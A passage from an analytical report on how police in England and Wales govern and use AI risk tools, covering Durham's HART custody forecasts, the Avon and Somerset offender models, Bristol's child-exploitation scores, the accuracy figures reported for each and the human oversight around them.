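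*Bridges* also gave force policies some legal weight. According to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the court held that because no statute specifically governed live facial recognition, police needed policies, at least local ones, for their use of it to be "in accordance with the law". A force that uses an intrusive technology without a proper policy may therefore be acting unlawfully, even though no Act requires one. It's less clear how far this extends to a tool that re-sorts records the police already hold.

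Forces do most of the checking themselves. Under the College's guidance, the project lead decides whether a tool moves beyond development, with input from lawyers, data protection staff and others. A senior leader authorises deployment. Ethics committees can ask hard questions, but the Centre recommended that external bodies advise rather than decide. Chief constables answer to elected police and crime commissioners, whose posts the government plans to abolish and replace. The ICO can enforce data protection law, but it doesn't approve each tool in advance.

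Privacy International, a campaign group, objected to this when the College consulted on drafts of the guidance. It argued that forces should already have been assessing their technologies against the laws the College cited, and that existing deployments suggested they weren't. It also doubted that the guidance would reliably lead officers to lawful decisions. This is a fair criticism of any guidance that mainly restates the law. The College's demands for testing, training and records add something, but only in forces that follow them.

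Some forces are adding outside scrutiny. In November 2026, Elworthy reported in *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI* that independent experts would examine how the county's police use AI, after concerns about transparency, fairness and public trust.

Cardoso (2026), writing for the civil liberties group Liberty in *Police use of AI*, goes further than Privacy International and says that for years forces introduced AI "without any governance or oversight". That overstates things, since ALGO-CARE dates from 2018, but nobody had to use it. Cardoso was responding to the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, Mark Rowley, who had argued that forces shouldn't have to wait for legislation each time they want to use a new technology. Cardoso agrees that waiting each time would be impractical.

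### How the Home Office and two forces put it

The Home Office factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 June 2026, makes chief officers responsible for deciding when and how their forces use AI. It also calls for clarity about who is accountable for the AI's performance and for what police personnel do with its output. This distinction is useful if, for example, DARAT wrongly grades a case as standard and a supervisor agrees, because one person should have to explain the tool's error rate and another why the supervisor accepted the grade.

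Forces turn this into rules for their own staff. Surrey Police and Sussex Police's *Artificial Intelligence Policy (Surrey and Sussex)* (2026) requires staff to retain human challenge and oversight "in all use of AI". The two forces recognise that wrong or biased outputs can still go unchecked when an algorithm only supports human decisions, which is more candid than most official descriptions of decision support. They want staff to understand how the algorithm works and to be trained well enough to be "fully equipped to identify any errors".

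No training could achieve that with a predictive risk tool, because an officer can spot a wrong date of birth or a missing conviction, but not an error in the prediction itself. The forces would do better to adopt Kent and colleagues' rule and ask officers to look for facts that the tool lacks.

The policy is more specific about the forces' own computer security. Technicians must not become over-reliant on the decisions of an AI security system. The forces suggest defining normal operations, auditing against that baseline regularly, investigating anomalies, and having a person verify recommendations at set checkpoints before acting on them. In the passage on automated decisions, the forces tell project staff to test tools and run parallel models. They set no routine like the security one for an officer who receives a score about a person, although the same precautions would suit a domestic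 abuse unit fairly well.

### What the PROBabLE Futures researchers found

Until 2026 there was no single place to find out which AI tools the police were using. PROBabLE Futures, a four-year research project led by Northumbria University, tried to provide one. Its interim report, *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Lawal and colleagues, 2025), covers "probabilistic" AI, which includes facial recognition, predictive risk tools and large language models. These systems produce estimates, so some of their outputs will be wrong even when the software works properly.

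The team spent a year building an interactive map and, according to Northumbria University, interviewed police officers, officials, lawyers, oversight bodies, academics and technology vendors between May 2025 and January 2026. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026) reports that the researchers identified 70 tools across the criminal justice system. Of these, 27 were live and around 34 were in pilots or trials, which leaves about nine in development. Cardoso's figure of "over 70 AI tools in use" is therefore too high. The true number of live tools could still be above 27, because the team pieced the map together from scattered sources.

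More than half of the tools came from commercial vendors. The College tells forces that they can explain a tool they built themselves better than a proprietary model bought from a supplier. Officers who take advice from a bought tool may have no colleague who can explain how it works.

The final report, *The use of probabilistic AI in law enforcement* (2026), uses the interviews to compare what designers intended with what users experience. According to Police Professional's summary, it concludes that the principle of keeping a human in the loop often exists in name only and gives a false sense of assurance. The researchers also found value in transcription, redaction, crime analysis and identifying vulnerable people, where forces had matched a carefully designed tool to a clear problem and evaluated it properly.

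The finding about human review deserves to be taken seriously because it comes partly from people who work with these systems. Marion Oswald, who co-wrote the interim report, also helped write ALGO-CARE and so had tried to make advisory use work. But interviews can't establish how often officers merely confirm an output. The word "often" in the finding also covers tools from facial recognition to drafting software, so it doesn't measure what custody officers or domestic abuse supervisors do.

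The researchers also warn that people may stop checking a tool as it approaches perfect accuracy, and so miss its rare errors. Predictive risk tools are nowhere near that accurate, so the researchers' warning about chains of AI systems is more pressing for them. Each system in a chain can inherit and compound the errors of the one before. For example, if software summarises an officer's notes and leaves out a threat, a risk tool that reads the summary will produce a lower score, and a supervisor who sees only the summary and the score has no way to notice the omission.

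### PoliceAI and its register

The government formally launched PoliceAI, a national centre for AI in policing, on 10 June 2026, about two weeks before the Northumbria team published its findings. The College hosts it, and the Home Office is providing £75 million over three years. Its laboratory will test commercial and open-source models, adapt them for British policing and give chief officers evidence about how well they work. This could greatly help forces with few data scientists, which would no longer have to choose between trusting a vendor and testing a product themselves.

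In *New AI centre to free up frontline time*, the NPCC promises that safeguards will keep human judgement and decision-making "central". The Home Office leaves it to chief officers, not the new centre, PoliceAI, to decide whether a particular use is ethical and to take operational decisions on a model's output. PoliceAI's work in its first year is mostly on other software, such as case file assistants, disclosure tools, CCTV analysis and transcription. Tools that score people for future violence or reoffending aren't on the list, so forces that use them may wait some time for national testing.

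PoliceAI also plans a public register of the AI that police forces use. In another announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, the government promised a first version by autumn 2026, developed with CENTRIC, a research centre at Sheffield Hallam University. By early December there seemed to be no news of its release, although it may have been released without an announcement.

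The Home Office says each register entry will describe what the tool does, why the force uses it, what risks the force has identified and how it reduces them. PoliceAI and police leaders are still agreeing what forces may withhold, and the Home Office expects the rules to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law. It "expects" every chief constable to complete the register and says it will act if they don't, but it hasn't announced a legal duty to do so. Statewatch's *England and Wales growing gap between power and regulation of police AI* argues that, in the wider reforms, the government's plans to centralise purchasing could improve public oversight, but its plans for controlling how forces use the technology are more limited.

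The announced headings don't include human involvement. A force would most naturally describe it as a way of reducing risk, and could write only that an officer always makes the final decision. Readers would learn more if the force had to state what the officer sees before the score appears, how long a review usually takes and what happens to cases below the threshold.

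## Durham's custody risk forecasts

In 2016 Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, installed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), software that forecast whether people under arrest would offend again. Geoffrey Barnes, a criminologist at the University of Cambridge, built it with the force. Durham has since stopped using HART, but it is unusually useful to study because the force published the tool's error rates and asked custody officers to make their own forecasts without seeing the tool's.

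A custody officer, normally a sergeant, decides what happens to a suspect after the first period in custody. The officer may release the suspect without further action, grant bail, keep the suspect in custody, bring a charge or give an out-of-court disposal, which deals with the offence without a prosecution. Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, explains that the existing guide to these decisions focused on the present offence rather than future danger. Sheena Urwin, who was Durham's head of criminal justice and led the project, worried that different sergeants were treating similar suspects differently.

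The developers also wanted to identify people who were safe to release. Barnes's colleague Lawrence Sherman argued in a University of Cambridge article that for every suspect on bail who kills someone, police lock up tens of thousands of non-violent suspects for longer than necessary.

### How HART reached a forecast

HART was a random forest, the same kind of model as DARAT. Barnes built it from about 104,000 custody events in Durham between 2008 and 2012. Each event was one suspect's passage through custody, so someone arrested five times counted five times. Most of the 34 predictors described past offending. The others included age, gender, postcode and the number of police intelligence reports on the suspect, but not race.

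Each of the model's 509 decision trees cast one vote on whether the suspect was at high, moderate or low risk of offending over the next two years. High risk meant a new serious offence, such as murder, robbery, grievous bodily harm, or a sexual or firearms offence. Moderate risk meant a non-serious offence, and low risk meant no offence.

The level with the most votes became the forecast, however narrow the margin. For one suspect from 2013, 198 trees voted low, 196 moderate and 115 high. The forecast was low, although 311 of the 509 trees predicted some new offence. If sergeants saw only the risk level, as Urwin seems to have envisaged, they couldn't have distinguished this suspect from another for whom 454 trees voted low.

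Police later arrested the first suspect for arson with intent to endanger life and grievous bodily harm, but a court acquitted the suspect. HART's statistics still count this as a serious offence that the model missed. Urwin examined two other errors of this kind, and in both the police made an arrest and then took no further action. Yeung and Harkens's phrase "arrest predictor" fits HART well because its statistics count arrests like these, which did not lead to convictions.

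HART's use of intelligence reports and postcodes deserves particular suspicion. The tool counted intelligence reports whether or not their contents were true. Suspects with high forecasts had 71 reports on average, and those with low forecasts had fewer than two. Much of that gap presumably reflects what the suspects had done, but some of it must reflect how closely the police were already watching them. Postcodes raise a similar problem. According to the WIRED article *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*, Durham was removing one of HART's two postcode predictors amid concern that the tool could discriminate against people from poorer areas.

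### Choosing which mistakes to make

When Barnes built the model, the force had to set cost ratios, which are weights for how much worse one kind of mistake is than another. Durham decided that the worst mistake was forecasting low risk for someone who then committed a serious offence.

Suppose that in a hypothetical group of 100 suspects with similar records, 20 will commit a serious offence within two years. A model that must give all 100 the same forecast will be wrong about 80 of them if it forecasts high risk and about 20 if it forecasts a lower risk. If every mistake counts the same, the lower forecast is better. But if the force decides that missing a serious offender is five times as bad as a false alarm, the 20 missed offenders count as much as 100 false alarms. That is more than the 80 false alarms from the high-risk forecast, so the model now forecasts high risk for all 100.

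If the two kinds of error are weighted equally, the model forecasts high risk only when the chance of a serious offence is above one in two. Weighting a missed serious offence five times as heavily as a false alarm lowers that threshold to one in six, so a suspect's forecast can change to high even though nothing about the suspect has changed.

HART had three risk levels instead of two, and Barnes applied its weights while building the trees, but the effect was the same. On the data used to build it, HART wrongly forecast high risk for about 2.8 suspects for every serious offender it placed in a lower group.

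A force can reasonably decide this openly, and doing so is probably better than leaving each sergeant to apply private weights. But a sergeant who sees "high" may think a serious offence is likely, when the force has decided that a much smaller chance is enough for that label. The sergeant could then add their own caution to a forecast that already includes the force's. Kent and colleagues want developers to make such choices explicit and open to scrutiny.

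### What the 98% and 88% figures measure

Urwin tested HART by running all 14,882 of Durham's custody events from 2013 through it and comparing the forecasts with the following two years of police records. Urwin later described this to MPs as independent validation. The data were independent because Barnes had not used them to build the model, but Urwin led the project and Barnes supervised the work. The table shows the results per 1,000 custody events.

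| Forecast | Serious offence followed | Only non-serious offence followed | No offence followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 63 | 100 | 22 | 185 |
| Moderate | 49 | 325 | 136 | 510 |
| Low | 7 | 58 | 240 | 305 |

HART's overall accuracy was 62.8%, the share of forecasts that matched the outcome. A rule that called everyone moderate would have scored 48%.

The BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* gave the public much better figures, reporting that low forecasts were accurate 98% of the time and high forecasts 88% of the time. Both figures come from the same test, but neither is the share of forecasts that were right.

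The 98% figure means that about 2% of suspects forecast as low risk went on to commit a serious offence. That was valuable to a force worried about releasing dangerous people. But 88% of all suspects had no serious offence on record in the next two years, so labelling everyone low risk would have scored 88% on the same measure. HART defined low risk as committing no offence of any kind, and by that definition its low forecasts were right 79% of the time.

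The 98% figure also leaves out the serious offenders to whom HART gave a moderate forecast. In the full data, about 834 suspects went on to commit a serious offence after HART gave them a low or moderate forecast. Only the 108 with a low forecast count against the 98%. HART gave a high forecast to 53% of the suspects who went on to commit a serious offence.

The 88% for high forecasts is more misleading because it counts suspects with any further offence on record. A high forecast was supposed to predict a serious offence, and only 34% of these suspects had one. About two in three high forecasts were therefore wrong, though Durham had chosen to accept many errors of this kind.

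Models usually do worse on new data, and HART's overall accuracy fell by about six percentage points from the estimate Barnes made when he built it. Recall for serious offences fell much further, from 73% to 53%. Urwin points out that recorded violence and sexual offences were rising after 2013, so the model was applying older patterns to a changing population. She concludes that HART's forecasts became more cautious as a result. On some measures they did, but the share of all cases in which someone forecast as moderate risk went on to commit a serious offence more than doubled, from 2.3% to 4.9%.

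### HART against the sergeants

Between 20 September and 9 November 2016, custody officers answered two on-screen questions about each adult suspect: whether police in the Durham area would arrest the suspect for a new offence within two years, and whether any of those offences would be serious. Their answers gave a forecast of high, moderate or low risk. HART made its own forecast, which the officers couldn't see.

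Urwin compared 888 pairs of forecasts by HART and officers and found that they agreed 56% of the time. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) gives the figure as 55.5%. These figures overstate how alike the judgements were, because both sides chose moderate more often than not. They would have agreed about 45% of the time if each had kept its own proportions but assigned its forecasts at random. They differed most over high risk. HART put 134 suspects in that group and the officers put 57, but only 14 suspects were in both.

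Urwin suspects that officers avoided both extremes because they feared being wrong in either direction. That may be so, but some of their disagreement with HART was also about how much caution to apply. An officer who thought a suspect had a one-in-four chance of committing a serious offence would sensibly answer "no" when asked whether they expected one, while HART's weighting of errors could turn the same chance into a high forecast. The officers had no way of knowing how much caution the force had chosen.

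Urwin's comparison couldn't show which forecasts were right. Barnes later did a two-year follow-up of suspects who had come into custody between September 2016 and October 2017. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports preliminary results in which HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. HART did clearly better with forecasts of low risk, of which 78.8% were correct, compared with 66.5% of the officers'. Overall accuracy is a slightly unfair test of HART because it counts all mistakes equally, and Durham had asked for a model that treated some mistakes as worse than others.

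Thompson also reports that, among people who returned to custody for a serious offence, HART had apparently rated 89.8% as high risk and officers 81.2%. This comparison is harder to interpret, because officers rated only 6% of suspects as high risk in 2016 and are unlikely to have given that rating to four in five serious offenders. The figures may count everyone with a moderate or high forecast.

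Barnes concluded that human judgement was "clearly worth listening to" and that HART's forecasts should never replace it. The results support him. They also give sergeants a reason to reconsider a low forecast of their own when HART's is higher. They don't show how sergeants responded to HART's forecasts, because the exercise was designed to hide those forecasts from them. Urwin thought officers might accept forecasts that confirmed what they already believed and disregard the rest.

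### Who could join Checkpoint

In evidence to the UK Parliament in December 2017, Urwin told MPs that HART's purpose was to support decisions about rehabilitation, particularly about a programme called Checkpoint. But press reports often presented it as a tool for deciding whom to keep in custody, and the developers encouraged this. The University of Cambridge article opens with Barnes describing a sergeant who must choose at 3am between bail and two days in a cell.

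Checkpoint defers a prosecution while the suspect gets help with problems such as addiction, homelessness or mental illness. Someone who completes the programme avoids a criminal conviction. Durham tested it in a trial that randomly assigned people to Checkpoint or the ordinary process.

During the trial, eligibility depended on a moderate forecast. Oswald and colleagues, including Urwin and Barnes, write that HART was developed partly to make suspects with a moderate forecast eligible. The WIRED article reports that suspects with a high or low forecast could not take part. A sergeant might therefore have had a good deal of discretion over a suspect with a moderate forecast and very little over one with a high forecast.

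The cost ratios therefore affected access to Checkpoint as well as public safety. In the 2013 data, 54% of suspects with a high forecast went on to commit only non-serious offences, which made them the people Checkpoint was for. Durham classed these as cautious errors, but under the trial's rule such a suspect would have lost a chance to avoid a conviction. The committee's chair asked Urwin whether a risk-averse tool might exclude suitable people. She agreed that this was true during the experiment, and said that sergeants would be able to consider all offenders afterwards.

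A moderate forecast was also less reassuring than the force might have thought. In the 2013 data, about 10% of the suspects who received one went on to commit a serious offence, compared with 12% of all suspects.

The chair asked whether sergeants ever put someone on Checkpoint against HART's forecast. Urwin replied that they did, but she had no figures. It isn't obvious how this fitted the eligibility rule. Sergeants may have been able to offer Checkpoint outside the randomised trial, or the rule may have been applied less strictly than it was written.

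The timing is also puzzling. The randomised trial began in August 2016, but custody staff still couldn't see HART's forecasts at the end of that year. Urwin told the BBC that HART did not affect sergeants' decisions during its trial period. Both could be true if someone used the forecasts to select people for Checkpoint without showing them to the sergeant. The sergeant's decisions would then have been independent of HART, but HART would still have determined who was eligible. A force that did this today, without an officer reviewing the excluded cases, would probably be making automated decisions in the ICO's sense, much like the hospital that sorts patients by score.

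Sergeants who could see HART's forecasts had good grounds for overriding some of them. HART used only Durham's records, so its forecasts did not reflect an offence in a neighbouring county. Urwin examined nine suspects in detail and found that national police databases, which sergeants could check, held extra intelligence on two of them, more criminal history on two, and warning markers, such as for violence or mental health, on five. The committee's chair still worried that people would come to apply the algorithm's answer routinely, and Urwin pointed to sessions in which the force had explained to custody officers how HART worked.

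The Checkpoint programme seems to have succeeded. In *Checkpoint*, Weir, Kilili and colleagues (2022) report a trial of 521 people in which those who received the programme reoffended less than those who received ordinary treatment. The trial doesn't show whether HART improved the selection of participants, because it didn't compare people whom HART selected with people whom sergeants would have selected unaided.

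### The case for "experimental" proportionality

Proportionality is the legal test of whether a public body has a good enough reason to interfere with someone's rights and goes no further than it needs to. A new forecasting tool is hard to judge by this test because nobody knows how much good it does until a force has tried it. Oswald and colleagues propose an "experimental" form of proportionality, under which forces could use unproven algorithms in a controlled and time-limited way, with ALGO-CARE as a guide, to find out whether decisions improve. Forces could not use such algorithms for some decisions, such as those that affect the right to life or the fundamentals of a fair trial.

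Durham did much of what such an experiment requires. It published a validation with unflattering results, collected officers' forecasts blind, and tested Checkpoint in a randomised trial. UK Parliament's *Algorithms in decision-making* (2018) also records the police inspectorate's view that wider use of Durham's technology could improve effectiveness and would probably be worth the cost.

Louise Amoore, a professor at Durham University, raised a more basic objection with the same inquiry. She questioned whether statistical inference belongs in criminal justice at all, since nobody can cross-examine it like a witness. Urwin's evidence contains a partial answer. A force can list everything that goes into an algorithm but not everything in a sergeant's mind, which may include the memory of having once arrested the suspect's father. That is a fair point about hidden bias, but a lawyer can ask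 a sergeant for reasons, which is harder to do with HART's more than 4.2 million interdependent decision points. Durham Constabulary refused to publish the code, though it said it would show it to a regulator.

Dillon Reisman of the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, told WIRED that accountability can "never just be a checklist" and that a force must first ask whether it should use such a tool at all. He added that auditors need to know how people act on an algorithm's output as well as how the code works. This second point is the stronger criticism of Durham, because a police experiment in advisory use should include a count of how often officers took the advice.

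The experiment also posed a risk to suspects who had no say in it. Officers read Checkpoint candidates a script inviting them to take part in a research study, but suspects whom HART had excluded received no such invitation. One person who wrote the proposal had built HART and another ran the project, so somebody else should decide when an experiment of this kind has succeeded or should stop. Kate Bowers, a crime scientist at University College London who gave evidence alongside Urwin, admired Durham's care but worried that forces with less expertise would copy the tool.

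### Why Durham stopped

According to Thompson, Durham stopped using HART in September 2020, after the research project finished, because of the resources needed to keep refining and refreshing the model to satisfy ethical and legal oversight. Kent and colleagues give the same reason but date the tool's use from 2018 to 2021. Thompson's end date is more exact and probably right. The start date depends on whether one counts the trial period.

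The expense was hard to avoid because HART's recall had dropped sharply on data from the next year, so a force that kept using it would have had to rebuild it regularly. Kent and colleagues also point out that using a tool distorts the data for its next version. Suppose Checkpoint works and a suspect with a moderate forecast commits no further offence. The forecast will look too high in the records. A model rebuilt from those records may rate such people as low risk, and under the trial's rule they would no longer qualify for the programme that had helped them. A trial that randomised whole areas or units could separate the two effects, but it would be expensive.

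Kent and colleagues, who met as a working group in Oxford in 2024, compare HART with OASys, COMPAS and the Active Risk Management System (ARMS), but don't reach a verdict on HART. All 43 forces in England and Wales use ARMS for registered sex offenders. An officer assesses six risk factors and five protective ones, combines them with a statistical score and decides how much priority the person should have, so the officer's judgement is part of the method. HART gave a sergeant a finished classification, with less guidance on how to combine it with their own view.

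Two officers can follow ARMS correctly and reach different ratings, which makes its errors harder to trace. A national evaluation also found that some forces lacked the staff time to complete it properly. For tools like HART, the group recommends that oversight bodies track how often officers raise or lower the tool's risk rating, with particular attention to cases where they lower it.

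## Offender scores in Avon and Somerset and in an unnamed English force

Durham's tool made forecasts about people already in custody. Avon and Somerset Police, whose area in south-west England includes Bristol, also score people who are not in custody, so the scores can influence whom officers look at in the first place. The force designed its Offender Management App to hold data on around 300,000 people. One senior officer, apparently referring to this app, spoke of a "league table" of the area's most dangerous criminals.

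The fullest account of the force's work is Wilding and Burgess's *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, a joint investigation by the non-profit newsroom Liberty Investigates and the magazine WIRED, published in June 2026. They trace the work back to 2014, when the force faced budget cuts, its chief constable was under suspension, and an official report had criticised the force for not following procedures meant to protect some victims of domestic abuse. Its head of performance called predictive analytics "the solution".

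Wilding and Burgess counted at least 23 models. Some estimated who would commit burglary or fail to turn up in court, and others estimated who would go missing or become a victim of domestic abuse. Avon and Somerset Police says on its *Data science* web page that it has deployed 40 to 50 models since 2013. This higher figure may include models that only forecast demand for officers.

The force says on the same page that an officer finalises every decision, and that none of its predictive analytics "assess the likelihood for an individual to commit a crime". The second claim is hard to reconcile with Avon and Somerset Police's *Predictive Data Science Models* (2025), a response to a freedom of information request, which describes the output of the force's Offender model as "Risk of reoffending". The force may mean that its scores rank people without giving a true probability, so that a score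 of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance. But officers will naturally take a higher score to mean that someone is more likely to offend, and the force tests the model by checking whether people do.

### How many people the Offender model finds

The Offender model supplies the app's risk scores. In 2025 the force reported that the model had a precision of 75.5%, meaning that about one in four of the people it flags do not offend, and a recall of 33.9%, meaning that it flags about one in three of the people who offend.

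Suppose 1,000 people in the data go on to offend. With recall of 33.9%, the model flags 339 of them and misses 661. Those 339 make up 75.5% of everyone it flags, so it flags 449 people in total, 110 of them wrongly. The force also reported accuracy of 99.2%, which makes it possible to estimate how many people the test covered.

| | Offend | Do not offend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 339 | 110 | 449 |
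| Not flagged | 661 | about 101,400 | about 102,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 101,500 | about 102,500 |

The accuracy figure means very little here, because a model that flagged nobody would be right about 99% of the time. The precision of 75.5% is more impressive, since it means that about three-quarters of the people flagged do offend again. But about two-thirds of the people who offend are not flagged, so a force that concentrated on the flagged names would need another way to find the rest.

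The model misses six people for every false alarm, roughly the reverse of the balance Durham chose. Avon and Somerset gave no reason for this balance when it released the figures.

The figures may also be unreliable. The force published a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.71 for the Offender model. This measure combines correct and incorrect results into one number, which is 1 for a perfect model. No model with this precision and recall can score above about 0.51, so at least one of the numbers is wrong or measures something else.

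The force reports that another model, which predicts repeat violence by adults, has precision of 98% and recall above 99%. Police tools are usually far less accurate, so these results seem more likely to reflect a flaw in the test than real accuracy. For instance, the force may have tested the model on cases used to train it. The requester also asked for data on true and false positives, which might have helped settle the matter, but the force replied that it didn't record this information separately.

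### The 13 models and the burglary list

Wilding and Burgess also obtained more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models, covering 2017 to 2024, and gave them to Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms. Eticas concluded that most of the models had low precision. Some of their results shifted sharply over time, which the firm said was "not typical of well-governed models in operational use".

For more than three years, the precision of a model for predicting burglars was below 10%, so fewer than one in ten of the people it flagged would have committed a burglary. It could still be useful. If one person in 200 commits a burglary, a list on which one in twelve does is much better than picking names at random. Such a list could justify sending leaflets about a drug treatment service, but it would be a poor basis for knocking on people's doors.

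The force replied that it had never deployed the burglary model and that an automated audit had kept producing results from an old file nobody had deleted. That is plausible, and if it's true, no one came under suspicion because of this model. But the force's performance records would then mix tools that officers used with tools they never saw, so an outsider couldn't tell from the scores alone which errors affected the public.

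The force says it updates or turns off models that perform badly, and that a police expert in the subject reviews each one before deployment. Its app for checking bias compared the average risk scores of white people and people of colour and showed no significant difference. Eticas rightly considered this comparison inadequate. Two groups can have the same average score even if the model wrongly flags people in one of them twice as often.

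Ethical review seems to have been less thorough than the force's website suggests. In March 2016 the force's ethics committee advised that the public must be told why and how the force was doing this work. Records released to Wilding and Burgess suggest that the committee didn't discuss predictive analytics after 2017. The website describes a separate data science ethics group that reviews every product and project. A spokesperson told the journalists that this group had never met, because no model had raised potential ethical issues.

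### Scoring children in Bristol

The force also built models for Bristol City Council. In 2015 the two organisations set up a joint team, Insight Bristol, under Gary Davies, a former police chief superintendent who had moved to the council. The team created the Think Family Database. According to Bristol City Council's *Insight Bristol*, the database covers about 55,000 families and uses data from social care, schools, housing, the police and the Department for Work and Pensions.

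Davies had a good reason for wanting it. A school might know a child was missing more and more lessons, while the police knew the child had recently seen domestic abuse at home. Either fact alone might not lead social services to act, but together they could show that the family was heading for a crisis. The team didn't ask families for consent, relying instead on laws that let public bodies share data to meet duties such as protecting children.

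The team then added models that gave children risk scores. The first, introduced in 2016, estimated the risk of sexual exploitation. The charity Barnardo's supplied anonymised data on about 1,000 children known to have suffered sexual abuse, and the model searched for other children with similar characteristics. Persistent absence from school or concerns about mental health, for example, raised a child's score. The model also checked for links to known victims or likely perpetrators. In 2019 the team added a model for criminal exploitation, such as gangs using children to carry drugs. It used data on rent arrears, housing support and free school meals.

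The Bristol Cable, a local news organisation that worked on the investigation, reports in *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* that social workers used the scores to decide which children to help first, and that the police used the models to look for potential predators. It also says that school safeguarding staff could see the scores through an app.

Critics objected that data of this kind largely records poverty. In *Pred-Pol-Pov*, Pearson, Bjerg Jensen and Adey (2024) used public documents to trace how data reached the force's apps from other organisations. They argue that the data makes poorer people highly visible to the police and other groups and crimes less visible. A map of data flows can't show how much weight a model gives each item, but the concern applies to a model that counts rent arrears. A child whose parents own their home and pay for a private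 therapist leaves fewer such records, so the model could easily overlook that child.

Yet the models seem to have got worse when the police stopped using the council's data. The force wanted to score children the same way across all five council areas it covers, but its attempts to agree data sharing with the other councils stalled, so it used only its own records. These include victims and perpetrators of crime but lack most of the social information. Exploited children often don't report what is happening to them, so police records alone are a poor way to find them. Council staff noticed that children they expected were missing from the results. In an email about the sexual exploitation model, one wrote that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring lower than people who had committed burglaries.

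The council stopped using both models in 2023. The Bristol Cable's *Surveillance isn’t safeguarding* (2026) gives the month as May and quotes the council's verdict that the models were "not fit for operational use". At about the same time, Social Finance, a non-profit, finished an independent review for Bristol and for Somerset Council, which was planning a similar system. The review found the database useful and said it could lead to "timelier responses" by child protection staff, but called the risk scores the "weakest element" of the project.

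Social Finance also wanted to test the models but couldn't because nobody could find the source code or the list of variables. Later responses to records requests suggested that neither the council nor the police had kept a record of why they dropped the models.

### Whether staff relied on the scores

Christine Townsend, the councillor who chairs Bristol's children and young people committee, said in 2026 that analytics had "never replaced professional human judgement or decision-making". She added that the current administration uses predictive analytics only to identify children at risk of leaving school without work, training or further education.

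Davies, who is now retired, told Wilding and Burgess that his staff weren't really using the scores to support their judgements, because they "didn't understand it and they didn't value it". He said most of the children with the highest scores already had social workers, so the model usually gave staff information they already had.

Some of what staff told Social Finance supports him. One said they wouldn't mention the database's information in a meeting because they weren't confident it was accurate enough. Another felt uncomfortable using it to guide work without knowing where the numbers came from.

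But one worker described spending a lot of time "methodically going through the 30 names", emailing people and checking the details, then more or less giving up because it took so long. For a while, this worker used judgement in the way supporters of advisory tools hope staff will. Even then, the list determined how the worker spent those hours and which 30 children got the attention. The checking lapsed without anyone deciding that the list was good enough to use unchecked or bad enough to withdraw.

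More worryingly, one worker said staff knew that some girls were being criminally exploited, "but they don't come up, we don't talk about them". If that is accurate, the model helped determine which cases staff discussed, and staff then applied their judgement to those cases. Townsend's statement could be true of every child they discussed without accounting for the harm to girls they didn't discuss.

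The scores had practical effects in the early years too. By 2018 the council was reporting that it had used the sexual exploitation model to find the children with the highest scores, and that it had allocated 243 cases to key workers in a year. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that staff ignored the model, unless Davies was thinking mainly of later years, when confidence had fallen.

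To test either account properly, an investigator would need to know what score a worker saw, what the worker already thought about the child, and what happened next. The Bristol Cable reports that records of how the models worked and how staff used them are missing, so its journalists couldn't verify Davies's claim. Townsend's claim is even harder to support, because it covers every decision over several years and a single clear exception would disprove it.

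The missing records also weaken the critics' case. Debbie Watson, a professor at the University of Bristol who has studied the project since 2022, believes the models seriously affected some young people. She may be right, but without the records it is very hard to tell which children were harmed by a wrong score or lost help because their scores were too low. The Children's Commissioner for England, Rachel de Souza, said cautiously that the tools "may have compromised" staff's professional judgement. Families can supply little of the missing evidence, since most of the people in the database don't know they are in it.

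### John Pegram's challenge

People who suspect they are on one of these systems have struggled to find out. The Bristol Cable describes a mother it calls Naila, whose 14-year-old son was punched in the face outside his school in March 2025. She says the police dropped the investigation and referred him to social services as being at risk of exploitation. When she asked the council what it held on him, it wanted the boy to send a letter of consent from his school email account. She hasn't been able to find out what led to the referral. It can't have been a new score from the exploitation models, which had closed almost two years before the assault.

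John Pegram, who leads a police accountability group in Bristol, has had legal help. He heard about the Offender Management App in 2023 and suspected that he was on it. Police had arrested him at an anti-fascist protest in 2017 for hitting an officer in the face. The officer accepted that it appeared to be an accident, but a court convicted Pegram of assault.

In early 2024 he asked the force how it was using his data, and it refused to say. Months later, after he had hired solicitors, it confirmed that he was on the app. In 2025 it told him that he had a profile but no risk score, because it hadn't linked him to any offence in the previous two years.

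That answer is partly reassuring, because it suggests that the force doesn't go on scoring people indefinitely, and it leaves Pegram with no score to contest. He still complains that he doesn't know what else the profile contains or how it might affect an officer who stops him. The force says that all its models follow the ALGO-CARE framework, under which people should be able to challenge the results, but Pegram needed solicitors and more than a year to find out that there was no score to challenge.

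In July 2025 his lawyers notified the force that he intended to bring a legal challenge. He wants the force to remove his details and scrap the whole programme. Wilding and Burgess disclose that Liberty, the civil liberties group and parent organisation of Liberty Investigates, is supporting the case. In June 2026 the force declined to comment on the dispute but said it was "identifying an independent party" to review its models. By early December there seemed to be no public news of a court hearing, a reviewer or any findings.

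### How seven officers used a risk score

The Bristol evidence comes mostly from council staff. For *Algorithmic policing*, Marciniak (2022) interviewed seven police officers in an unnamed, mid-sized English force about how they used risk scores. The interviews took place in 2018 and lasted about an hour each, and the officers showed him the software as they talked. The seven included detectives, neighbourhood officers and officers who supervise known offenders.

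The force calculated each score by multiplying two numbers, one of which was an estimate of how likely the person was to reoffend. This estimate came from a single decision tree, which developers had built from two years of data on prolific offenders. The tree used the offences the person had committed in the last two years, including their type and number, how recent they were and how far apart.

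The other number measured harm. Each type of offence had a fixed value, such as 100 for murder and 40 for burglary, and the software added up the values over the person's whole criminal career. It was meant to count only offences that had led to a conviction or were still before the courts.

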